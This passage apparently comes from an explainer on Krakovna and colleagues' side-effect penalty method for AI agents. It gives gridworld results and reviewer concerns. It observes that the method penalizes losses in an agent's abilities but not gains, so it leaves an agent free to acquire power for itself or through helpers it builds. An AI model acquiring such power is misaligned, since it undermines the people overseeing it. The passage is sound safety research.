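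|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

When Krakovna and colleagues submitted the method to NeurIPS, some reviewers worried that it relied on gridworlds, simple rewards and the absence of randomness. The reply satisfied them, but the proof still covers only worlds without randomness, and someone still has to supply the default policy.

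The method should work fairly well even if the agent builds helpers, because it counts only what the agent has become less able to do. If each future task specifies the entire world, the method even penalizes building a helper, since the agent would have to dismantle it to reach any state without one. But the method doesn't count gains in ability, so it doesn't discourage an agent from acquiring power, either for itself or for something it builds.
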